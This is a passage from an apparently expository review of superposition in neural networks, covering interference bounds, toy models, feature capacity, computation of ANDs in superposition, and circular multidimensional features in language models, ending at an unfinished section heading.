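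How much further could any linear readout go? An argument like the one behind the total-overlap bound gives an explicit limit. Because feature values can be negative, an input can make the k largest off-diagonal entries of a row all interfere in the same direction, so their absolute values must add up to less than ε. We divide each row by its diagonal entry, which is more than 0.5 when the tolerance is 0.5. The k largest entries now add up to less than 1, and for k² < m the squares of all the off-diagonal entries in the row add up to at most m/k². The rank of a table is at least the square of its diagonal sum divided by the sum of all its squared entries, so

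d ≥ m² / (m + m²/k²) = m / (1 + m/k²)

For a million features and a width of 4,096, this inequality fails once k reaches 65. The largest number of active features that linear readouts can handle in the worst case therefore lies between 10 and 64 at this width and tolerance.

### Why a bias and an activation function don't raise the limit

Neurons and SAE encoders add a bias to dot products and apply an activation function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues prove that these steps don't improve the growth rate for detecting features that are either present or absent. Suppose σ(w·x + c) is positive exactly when a feature is present, and σ never decreases as its input increases. Then w·x must be larger for every activation with the feature than for any activation without it, so a threshold on w·x alone would separate the two groups equally well.

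They then show that separating the groups with thresholds needs the same order of width as reading out the values, provided k is less than √m. They scale the readout vectors so that the diagonal entries of the table are 1. A feature present alone must pass its threshold, so the threshold is below 1. If the width is too small, the same combination of Alon's theorem, Turán's theorem and the pigeonhole principle yields k features that push some readout across its threshold.

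The result applies to linear probes and to the encoders of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, because each probe or latent depends on a single dot product. It does not apply to TopK SAEs, where the threshold for a latent to stay active depends on the other latents. Garg and colleagues leave open how much better a two-layer decoder could do.

Choosing the threshold to suit a particular set of directions can still increase the number of active features that can be read out. The polynomial vectors have no negative coordinates, so their interference is never negative. If all active features have the value 1, a present feature always scores at least 1, and an absent one scores at most 3k/64. A threshold just below 1 therefore separates them perfectly for up to 21 active features, compared with 10 for a threshold of 0.5.

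### Representation vectors can be highly correlated

In the cat-and-happy example, the representation vectors overlapped and the readouts were still exact. Garg and colleagues show that the overlap can be much stronger, even with many features. Take nearly orthogonal unit vectors c_1 to c_m and two more, p and q, and let

a_i = c_i + λp and b_i = c_i + λq

With λ = 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and so do any two readout vectors. A feature's own representation and readout vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The readouts still work because b_i·a_j is nearly the same as c_i·c_j. Every active feature adds the same large component 3p to the activation, but the readout vectors are nearly orthogonal to p, so this component has little effect on the readouts. If p and q are exactly orthogonal to each other and to all the c_i, the shared components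 cause no interference and use only two extra dimensions.

This is why the lower-bound proof has to do more than show that a large set of representation vectors must contain overlapping pairs. A high cosine similarity between two concept directions also doesn't mean that a linear readout would confuse the concepts.

The lengths of the vectors limit this freedom. In the example, the representation and readout vectors all have length √10, or about 3.2. Long readout vectors magnify noise in the activation. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the tolerance is small, each feature's readout vector must point in nearly the same direction as its representation vector, and the representation vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

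### Interference on a typical input

In the worst case, all of an input's active features interfere with the same readout in the same direction. On most inputs, some of the interference is positive and some is negative, so it partly cancels out. Suppose the representation vectors are random and k features, chosen without regard to their directions, are active at full strength. Each overlap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the interference in the readout of an absent feature is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of √(k/d).

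At a width of 4,096 and k = 100, the standard deviation is 0.156. If we count a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, an absent feature causes a false alarm when its readout is more than 3.2 standard deviations above its mean. The probability of this is about 0.0007, so a million features give about 700 false alarms. For fewer than one false alarm per input, k can be at most 45. We calculated these values and those in the table ourselves, for a million features and a width of 4,096.

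| Active features k | Standard deviation | False alarms / missed features at threshold 0.5 | False alarms / missed features at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.105 | 0.9 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 690 / 0.1 | 4 / 3 |
| 200 | 0.221 | 12,000 / 2 | 770 / 17 |
| 400 | 0.313 | 55,000 / 22 | 13,000 / 67 |

The threshold strongly affects the number of false alarms because absent features vastly outnumber present ones. When k = 100, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes more than 99% of false alarms and misses only about 3 of the 100 active features.

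These errors are easy to overlook when we test one concept at a time. With k = 100 and a threshold of 0.5, a single readout gives a false alarm on only 0.07% of the texts that lack its feature. Its accuracy would be above 99.9% on a test set where half the texts have the feature. But if 100 of a million features are active on each text, the average feature is present in only 0.01% of texts, so about seven out of eight alarms on ordinary text would be false.

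Research on hyperdimensional computing, which represents symbols as long random vectors and a set of symbols as the sum of their vectors, found the same difference between the worst case and the typical case. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, test whether a symbol belongs to a set by taking the dot product of its vector with the sum and comparing it with a threshold of one half. If the test has to work for every possible set of k symbols, their guarantee requires k to be much smaller than √d. If it only has to work with high probability for one set, chosen independently of the random vectors, a width of order k·log m is enough. For vectors of random signs, their bound on the probability of any error comes to

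2m exp(−d/(8k))

With a million symbols and a width of 4,096, this guarantees at least a 99% probability of a test without errors for sets of up to 26 symbols (our arithmetic). This limit is lower than our figure of 45 because the bound is conservative and because we allowed almost one error per input when calculating that figure.

Thomas and colleagues note that earlier work, including *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018), had used the central limit theorem to reach the same linear relation between k and d. Frady and colleagues also compare storing a sum of vectors with storing a single vector. With a single vector, errors occur only if two symbols happen to have the same random vector, so the number of symbols can be a large fraction of the number of possible vectors. With a sum of just two vectors, the number of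 symbols must be drastically smaller to keep interference under control.

In the typical case, a fixed linear readout followed by a threshold needs a width proportional to k, as sparse optimisation does in the worst case. For 100 active features out of a million and a threshold of 0.5, a width of about 9,000 keeps the expected number of false alarms below one, whereas the worst-case formula gives a width of 2.2 million.

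The calculation may not carry over to a language model. Features that often occur together may have overlapping directions, and their interference would then add up more often than chance predicts. Active features also differ in strength, and one with a value of 0.3 would usually stay below either threshold. Any part of the activation that the features don't explain also adds to the error. Thomas and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the sum of noise and interference has to stay below one half.

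### What a nonlinear step adds

A threshold is a nonlinear step. It doesn't let a readout separate inputs that a linear readout mixes up, but it can greatly reduce the average error. The earlier example from Shi and colleagues, with two features in one dimension and the activation x = z_1 − z_2, shows why. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the variance of z_1 is p(1 − p) and that of x is twice as large. The covariance of z_1 and x is p(1 − p). The squared correlation, which is the share of variance that the best linear readout explains, is therefore

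p²(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p) · 2p(1 − p)) = 1/2

The best linear estimate of z_1 is p + x/2. For rare features, the estimate is about 0.5 when only the first feature is present and about −0.5 when only the second is, although the correct values are 1 and 0. Dividing x by 2 halves the interference but also halves the signal.

ReLU removes this trade-off because it fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Dividing this error by the variance gives p/(1 − p), so ReLU explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. This share is still 89% if each feature is present in 10% of inputs.

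The same limit applies to larger numbers of features. Shi and colleagues show that for m uncorrelated features with equal variance in d dimensions, any linear readout leaves a total squared error of at least m − d times the variance of one feature. Linear readouts therefore explain at most d/m of a feature's variance on average. This is one half for two features in one dimension and 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

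Yet in the same space, a threshold of 0.5 identifies 45 active features with about one error per input. By the same measure, the thresholded readout explains about 98% of the variance (our arithmetic). The two numbers are compatible because each feature is almost always absent. Without a threshold, slight interference in nearly a million absent features adds up to a much larger squared error than the 45 active features contribute. The threshold sets these small values to zero. Explained variance is therefore a poor measure of whether linear directions carry enough information to detect rare features.

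### Computing new features

A layer also has to derive new features from old ones, for example "a legal text in French" from "legal" and "French". Theorists study this with the logical AND. One neuron can compute the AND of two features with values of 0 or 1, because ReLU(z_1 + z_2 − 1) is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. In the Universal-AND problem, a layer has to compute the AND of every pair of m features. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that a network can reuse the same weights for unrelated pairs when its inputs are sparse.

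*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction for computing the AND of two features. Each neuron adds up a small random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so after the ReLU it is positive only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read out the AND of "legal" and "French", the construction averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. A French text about cats wrongly activates the neurons in this group whose subsets also contain "cat", but they are a small fraction of the group, so the average stays close to zero.

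If each of the m features has its own input coordinate, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a width of order √m is enough, up to logarithmic factors. Both results hold for a fixed number of active features. But the logarithmic factors can be large. Shi and colleagues point out that the first bound contains the eighth power of log m, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

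Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of concepts linearly readable. A probe can therefore detect a combination of two concepts even if training never built that combination and no later layer uses it. They suggest that this could explain Marks's 2024 finding that probes can detect the exclusive-or ("one or the other but not both") of arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models.

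Computing with features requires more accurate readouts than detecting them does. Two features can each be perfectly separable even when the gap between present and absent is arbitrarily small, and Hänni and colleagues show that in some such cases no single MLP layer makes their AND separable. They therefore require every readout to lie within ε of 0 or 1. Errors would still grow from layer to layer, so they alternate the computing layers with error-correcting layers that push the values back towards 0 and 1. They sketch a proof that a network built this way can imitate a logical circuit of width m on nearly all sparse inputs, using a network width of order m^(2/3)·k², up to logarithmic factors. As weak evidence that trained networks also correct errors, they cite an experiment in which small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small barely affected its output.

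### A limit on computed features

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network of width d can compute at most order d²/log d features of this kind, although it can store exponentially many. In their proof, the network must compute the ANDs of n pairs of features, listed in a fixed order. Each list defines a different function and so requires different weights, which means the weights must hold enough bits to specify the list. That takes order n·log n bits, but a fixed number of d-by-d weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds only order d² bits, so n can be at most order d²/log d. The bound still holds if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed share, below one half, of a suitable set of test inputs.

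For example, an MLP layer with a width of 4,096 and four times as many neurons has about 134 million weights, which hold 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. Picking one of the 500 billion possible pairs of a million features takes about 39 bits, so the weights can specify at most about 55 million pairs (our arithmetic). The limit is higher if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, because a list of pairs then takes fewer bits.

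The construction for all pairs computes more features than this limit seems to allow. It computes order m² ANDs with a width of order √m, so a width of d gives order d⁴ features. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. The all-pairs task is a single fixed function that takes very few bits to describe, while Adler and Shavit's limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of pairs, depending on its weights. A particular set of features with a regular pattern can need much less width. The limit is relevant to a language model to the extent that the combinations the model has to learn follow no such pattern, as with arbitrary facts about the world.

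Adler and Shavit also show how to come close to the limit. Their network computes any list of n ANDs with order √n·log n neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. For features that appear in few pairs, it assigns each AND a small random set of neurons and sends both inputs to that set. These neurons add the two inputs, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. The next layer averages over the set, which reduces interference from other sets that share some of its neurons. A threshold then removes what remains, so the final result is exact and such networks can be chained without accumulating errors.

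The construction assumes at most two active features. For k active features, its width grows by a factor of order k·2^k·log m. With 10 active features, k·2^k is about 10,000, so we can learn little from the construction about networks with dozens of active features. The construction and the work of Hänni and colleagues both assume that each feature is either present or absent.

### Do trained networks compute in this way?

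The constructions show which weights would work, but training may not find them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit reported in 2025 that small networks trained on lists of ANDs developed separate sets of neurons for individual outputs. But experiments by Shi and colleagues on a different task show how easily such evidence can mislead.

In the first experiment, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower error than a network that applies ReLU perfectly to 50 features and ignores the rest, which suggested that each neuron was helping to compute several features. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that a fixed random embedding in the set-up had mixed the features slightly, so the network was also learning to reproduce this linear mixture. When they removed the mixture from the task, the advantage disappeared.

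Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the clean task with different measures of error. With squared error, it handled half of the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it spread the error over all 100 features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activity pattern to another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested.

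This arrangement resembles Hänni and colleagues' random subsets, but it is less accurate than their theorem requires, since the outputs rose by only about 0.81 when they should have risen by 1. The network computed more features than it had neurons only when the error measure penalized ignoring a feature heavily enough.

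## How do trained networks spread features over their dimensions?

Within the limit set by geometry, training determines how many features a network represents and where their vectors point. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. So in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

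### From dropping features to overlapping them

The input to the toy model is a list of m feature values. Each value is 0 with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers and then estimates every value from them:

x = Σ z_i a_i

ẑ_i = ReLU(a_i·x + c_i)

Each vector a_i serves as both representation vector and readout vector. Training adjusts the vectors and the constants c_i to minimise the average of

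Σ I_i (z_i − ẑ_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much errors in feature i count.

In one experiment, the network had to fit 20 features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions. When all the features were always active, it gave the five most important ones orthogonal vectors and shrank the other fifteen vectors to almost zero. With sparser features, it represented more than five, with overlapping vectors. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs with opposite vectors. A network without the ReLU kept only the top five features at every sparsity.

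Two equally important features in one dimension show why sparsity matters. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other. If the network drops the second feature, its best estimate of that feature is the constant p/2, and the expected error is p/3 − p²/4. If it instead overlaps the features, using the vectors 1 and −1 with a ReLU, errors occur only when both are active, and the expected error is p²/3. Overlapping gives a smaller error when p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.05 the error is 19 times smaller. If the second feature is ten times less important than the first, overlapping reduces the error only when p is below 0.16 (our arithmetic).

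Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a range of sparsities and importances. The solutions switched abruptly between three outcomes for a feature, which was either left out, shared the dimension or had the whole dimension to itself. In larger networks, a slightly negative c_i also removed small positive interference, and vectors slightly longer than 1 made up for the signal lost as a result.

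They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The number of features these networks learned rose with sparsity, but at a given sparsity it was proportional to the width, whereas the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with width. The typical-case calculation for random directions explains the difference, because interference depends on k/d, and if all features are equally common, each additional feature raises k, the average number of active features. The number of features in a language model could grow faster than its width if most of the additional features are very rare.

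### Feature capacity

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = |a_i|⁴ / Σ_j (a_i·a_j)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1. Overlap with other features lowers the capacity, and a feature that the network drops has a capacity of 0. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity "dimensionality".

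The capacities of all features add up to at most d. To prove this, take the m-by-m table of dot products and let g_i be its i-th column. The i-th entry of g_i is |a_i|², and the squared length of g_i is the denominator of C_i. Since the table's rank is at most d, all its columns lie in a subspace with at most d dimensions. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and let q_i be its projection onto that subspace. Then e_i and q_i have the same dot product with g_i, so

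|a_i|² = e_i·g_i = q_i·g_i ≤ |q_i| |g_i|

Squaring both sides and dividing by |g_i|² gives C_i ≤ |q_i|². The values |q_i|² add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most d.

If five unit vectors point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each is at 72 degrees to two of the others and at 144 degrees to the other two. The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 2/5. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

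The networks with 400 features often split their space into small orthogonal subspaces, each containing a few features arranged in a regular shape. Features in different subspaces don't interfere with each other.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
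| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neatness is partly specific to their toy model. Scherlis and colleagues studied a different toy model, trained to estimate a weighted sum of squared feature values. Its features formed a single large group without such shapes.

Random directions come close to the minimum total overlap, so they also use nearly all the available capacity. The capacities of a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions add up to about 4,080 (our arithmetic), so a high total doesn't show that training arranged the features better than random. A feature with low capacity can still be readable. When features are uncorrelated and vary equally, capacity equals the squared correlation between a feature's value and its linear readout, which doesn't include the benefit of applying a threshold to that readout.

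Scherlis and colleagues show that the best allocation gives each feature more capacity until the loss reduction from adding a little more falls to a threshold λ, which is the same for all features. A feature gets no capacity if this marginal benefit starts below λ, and a full dimension if it stays above λ. Features share dimensions only if additional capacity brings diminishing returns.

In their toy model, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis K, the average fourth power of a feature's value after scaling to mean 0 and variance 1. For K up to 3, the value for a normal distribution, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing. For higher K, features with an importance between 2λ/(K − 1) and λ share dimensions. A feature that is 0 on 99% of inputs and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with equal probability has a kurtosis of 100. For such features,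 this range runs from 2% of λ to λ (our arithmetic), so sparsity allows sharing among features that differ about fiftyfold in importance.

### Overlap and loss in wider models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gave features in the toy model different frequencies, as words have in language, and measured how the loss changes with width. The experiments controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented roughly the d most frequent features and dropped the rest. With a reversed rule that pushed every vector's length towards 1, the network represented all the features.

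When a network of width d drops features, its loss is proportional to their total frequency. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss falls only as 1/d^0.2 in the ideal case, so doubling the width reduces it by 13%. When the network represents all features, the loss falls roughly as 1/d, so doubling the width about halves it. In networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the fitted exponents for this decline were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. Only very steep distributions gave a faster decline.

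The error in the second case comes from squared overlaps, which average about 1/d. The loss was also roughly proportional to the average number of active features. Both results match the interference variance of k/d for random directions.

The trained vectors weren't entirely random, however. The most frequent features had a mean squared overlap close to the minimum that the Welch bound allows, and their overlaps usually varied less in size than those of random vectors. This group contained about d²/2 features, where d is the network's width, and the rarer features outside it overlapped more. At a width of 4,096, the same rule would give a group of about 8.4 million features. That is a long extrapolation, because networks wider than about 140 dimensions could fit all 10,240 features in the group, so they couldn't show a limit on its size (our arithmetic).

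For language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the output matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for every possible next token. They examined models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. No token had a vector of length zero, even though tokens far outnumber dimensions. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, but the data were so noisy that they didn't fit a line.

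To connect overlap with loss, they consider an idealised case in which the final activation points exactly along the correct token's output vector u_i and has length 1. The correct token's score is then |u_i|, and another token j gets the score s_j = u_i·u_j/|u_i|. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token:

L = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(s_j − |u_i|))

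When the sum is small, L is about equal to it. For small s_j, exp(s_j) is about 1 + s_j + s_j²/2. Liu and colleagues argue that the first two terms hardly depend on width, because the language data determine the lengths of the vectors and how closely interchangeable tokens such as "cats" and "dogs" lie together. The remaining part is

½ exp(−|u_i|) Σ_{j≠i} s_j²

so if squared overlaps fall as 1/d, this part of the loss does too. On four text collections, the measured losses fit a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04.

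An exponent near 1 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from processing in the layers falls at a similar rate. The fit also uses 16 constants, one for each combination of model family and text collection.

Adding features hardly changes the average overlap, but it increases the total. At a width of 4,096, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others must add up to at least about 7 on average with 32,000 features, and at least about 243 with a million (our arithmetic).

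These measurements support the claim that typical overlap scales as 1/√d, where d is the width, but they don't determine the constant factor. In the token embeddings that Guha measured, the overlap statistic was between 1.4 and 3 times its value for random directions. If features overlapped twice as much as random directions, only a quarter as many could be active at once for the same amount of interference. Measuring the output vectors of tokens also doesn't tell us how many other features a middle layer represents.

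### When overlap helps

The calculations for random directions treat interference as noise because they assume that features occur independently. Suppose instead that two features always have the same value z and share one dimension, with a_1 = a_2 = 1/√2. The activation is x = (z + z)/√2, and the readout of the first feature is

a_1·x = z/2 + z/2 = z

Each feature has a capacity of only 1/2, yet both readouts are exact because interference supplies half of the correct value. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to any number of features. Suppose the feature values, after subtracting each feature's mean, vary only within a d-dimensional subspace. In the best linear solution, the interference in feature i's readout is then exactly (1 − |a_i|²) z_i, which makes the readout equal to z_i.

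This solution also has smaller weights. Its squared vector lengths add up to d, while those of a network that relies on ReLU to filter interference add up to about m, because each of the m features needs a vector of about length 1. Weight decay therefore favours using the correlations. In Liu and colleagues' networks, where the features were independent, stronger weight decay instead led to dropped features, because only correlated features can have short vectors without a loss of accuracy.

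Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on realistic correlations, using the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing words such as "the". Each word is a feature with the value 1 if it appears in a passage and 0 otherwise. They trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to compress each passage's list of values. At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but returned when they added weight decay.

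At a width of 1,000, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they usually occur with, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". A principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, produced the same circle directly from the word data, so the shape reflects which months appear together in text.

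When correlated features share dimensions, an input with only one of them can produce a false reading of the other. In the two-feature example, an input with only the first feature gives both readouts a value of one half, the same as an input with only the second. Prieto and colleagues find that ReLU and a negative constant can remove some of these false readings, so a network can use helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference.

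How networks arrange features depends on how many dimensions are available. In a test with 12 features correlated in a ring, networks with fewer than 6 dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with 6 to 10 dimensions placed them in opposite pairs, and those with 12 gave each feature its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues had earlier seen a similar progression. Their networks gave correlated features orthogonal vectors when possible and otherwise placed them close together. When there were too few dimensions even for that, the networks merged two features into one average direction. Features that rarely occurred together tended to get opposing vectors.

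Correlations can change the earlier estimates considerably. Suppose ten active features about winter each overlap by 0.05 with an absent feature for Christmas. Together they raise its readout by 0.5, which reaches the threshold. Ten unrelated features with random directions at a width of 4,096 would cause interference with a standard deviation of only 0.05 (our arithmetic). The estimate of 45 active features with about one false alarm is therefore too optimistic when absent concepts are closely related to present ones. The same overlap makes concepts that are present less likely to be missed.

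### Is feature geometry random in language models?

Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoder latents with related meanings cluster. If a model placed its features at random, the nearest neighbours of a feature would have unrelated meanings. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in the right order. A theory in which overlap is only a side effect of limited space doesn't predict this order.

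It is uncertain how common such clear shapes are. When Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,000 groups of similar latents from Mistral 7B, only the days and months stood out. But they judged the groups from two-dimensional plots, which could hide more complicated shapes. The evidence also comes from SAE latents, which may not match the model's own features.

When a model places related features close together, the count of nearly orthogonal directions neither predicts how many features the model has nor sets an upper limit on that number. The count assumes that every pair's overlap stays below a small threshold, and a model can represent additional features by letting related ones exceed it. The bounds on total squared overlap and on total capacity still apply, because they hold for any arrangement of vectors.

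### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use SAE latents to estimate the number of features in a trained network. They add up each latent's values over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share p_i. The effective number of features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares:

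F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one latent has 70% of the activation and three have 10% each, F is 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and interpret a ratio above 1 as superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into 5 neurons. The SAE estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the models' weights. Transformers that reverse or sort short sequences gave ratios of at most 1, even after compression, and compressing them further made them fail at the task. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the features in such tasks are active too often to share dimensions, which would fit the role of sparsity in the toy models.

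In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the estimated number of effective features was highest in an early MLP layer, where about 21,000 SAE latents were sometimes active. Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features for that layer in one place and a peak of 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in another. The MLP layers generally had the highest estimates, followed by the residual stream and then the attention layers.

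These numbers depend on the SAE's settings. Bereska and colleagues tested a network with 64 hidden neurons, varying the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of 0.01, F kept growing with the dictionary as the SAE split features into finer pieces. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off, and with a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed the features entirely. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings.

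F measures how evenly activation is spread over the latents. Even with a perfect SAE, it would not equal the number of features a network can represent, because rare features add little to it. Suppose a layer has a million features and the i-th most active has a share of activation proportional to 1/i. Then F is about 11,000 (our arithmetic). Bereska and colleagues describe F as the number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, but encoding these million features that way would take a million neurons, since 11,000 dimensions have room for only 11,000 orthogonal vectors. A network with an F of 5,600 could have far more than 5,600 features, so this value can't be used to confirm or refute the counts for random directions.

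### Do networks suppress small interference?

The estimates with thresholds assume that later layers ignore small readouts, and Hänni and colleagues' construction relies on error correction between layers. If trained networks do suppress small errors, a small change to an activation should barely affect the output.

Stefan, a researcher at Apollo Research, tested this on GPT-2 small. He ran the model on ten-token sequences and, just before the second layer, rotated the last token's residual stream activation towards a random direction without changing its length. He measured how much this changed the model's next-token predictions. For activations from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Synthetic activations drawn from a normal distribution showed no such plateau.

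A threshold could produce this result. Rotating an activation by 40 degrees leaves 77% of its strength in the original direction and adds a random component. In 768 dimensions, that component's effect on any one feature's readout has a standard deviation of 0.023 times the activation's length. With 30 orthogonal features active at full strength, the length is about 5.5 and the standard deviation about 0.13, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove nearly all of the random change (our arithmetic).

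The calculation would work equally well without superposition, because it needs only linear features and a threshold. A commenter on Stefan's post made a similar objection. Stefan agreed that the results don't support one particular theory of superposition, but he still thinks that explaining them requires some form of error correction. He also acknowledges that the plateaus may only reflect how GPT-2 behaves on activations unlike those it normally produces.

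Interference from real features might affect the output differently from random changes. In a second experiment, Stefan moved activations towards those from other texts, which should change fewer features by larger amounts. The output changed sooner than it did with random directions. He later became less confident in this result because further work with Lee suggested that the choice of baseline explained much of the difference.

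The plateaus make the estimates for readouts with thresholds more plausible than those for purely linear readouts, at least when errors are spread thinly over many features. But we can't use the plateaus to work out how many features GPT-2 small can keep active at once, because they don't show the threshold for any one feature.

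## What changes when a concept takes up a subspace instead of one direction?

The calculations so far gave each feature one representation vector and one number for its strength. This suits "the text is in French" better than the day of the week. If the seven days lay in order along one direction, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, although Monday follows Sunday. On a circle, consecutive days are always adjacent, and "two days later" is the same rotation from any starting day.

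A circle needs two dimensions, so the feature takes up a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. If the subspace has dimension r, the feature's contribution to the activation changes from z_i a_i to

z_i1 v_i1 + … + z_ir v_ir

where the v's are orthogonal directions of length 1 and the z's give the position within the subspace.

### When is a feature irreducible?

Any two unrelated features can be grouped into a plane and called a two-dimensional feature. To exclude such groupings, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are independent or that form a mixture. Latitude and longitude may vary independently, which would make the feature they form reducible. In a mixture, some of the inputs lie in a lower-dimensional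 part of the space, separate from the rest. Dog breeds form a mixture if each breed has its own direction, because only one of these directions is active at a time.

A full circle passes both tests. Its two coordinates depend on each other under every rotation, and a straight line contains at most two of its points. Seven exact points on the circle would strictly fail the second test, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Since real activations satisfy the conditions only approximately, Engels and colleagues measure how reducible they are with two scores. One is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The other is the largest share of activations that fits into a narrow band around a line.

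They searched GPT-2 small by sorting about 25,000 SAE latents into 1,000 clusters with similar decoder vectors, then rebuilding activations from one cluster at a time. On the combined scores, the clusters for days of the week, years of the 20th century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the feature was active, which also set the circle's radius, so the shape is closer to a cone and takes up three dimensions.

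### Do models use the circles?

Engels and colleagues tested three models on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, although it also represents days and months in circles, so a circle in the activations doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

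For the two larger models, they fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then replaced this point with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points that don't correspond to any day, at many angles and distances from the centre, and found that Mistral's answer changed with the angle.

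These interventions show that the model can get the day from the circle alone in this task. The rest of the activation may have held other copies of this information, which averaging would have erased. In layer 8, where the researchers had found both planes, the plane from the SAE clusters worked nearly as well as the probe's plane. When they applied the two planes unchanged in layer 6, only the SAE's plane still worked.

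Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, confirm the circles in Mistral 7B. They found a subspace for the months of the year. When they removed the activation's component in that subspace, the probability that the model's next word was a month fell from 86% to 41%. In other prompts, adding a vector from this subspace raised the probability from 6% to 79%, while vectors from unrelated subspaces and random vectors raised it to 8% at most.

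We don't yet know how many dimensions a typical concept takes up in a language model. For vision models, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) estimate two to four in *Structuring Sparsity*. They learned a dictionary of subspaces for the image model DINOv3, and the average number of dimensions in use levelled off near three, even when each subspace could have 16. They suggest that the spatial nature of vision may explain this, so the estimate may not carry over to text.

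A circular concept can also take up more than one plane. In the image model InceptionV1, as a curve turns through all orientations, its representation circles once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These three planes, six dimensions in total, account for 89% of the variance in the identified subspace.

### How many subspaces fit?

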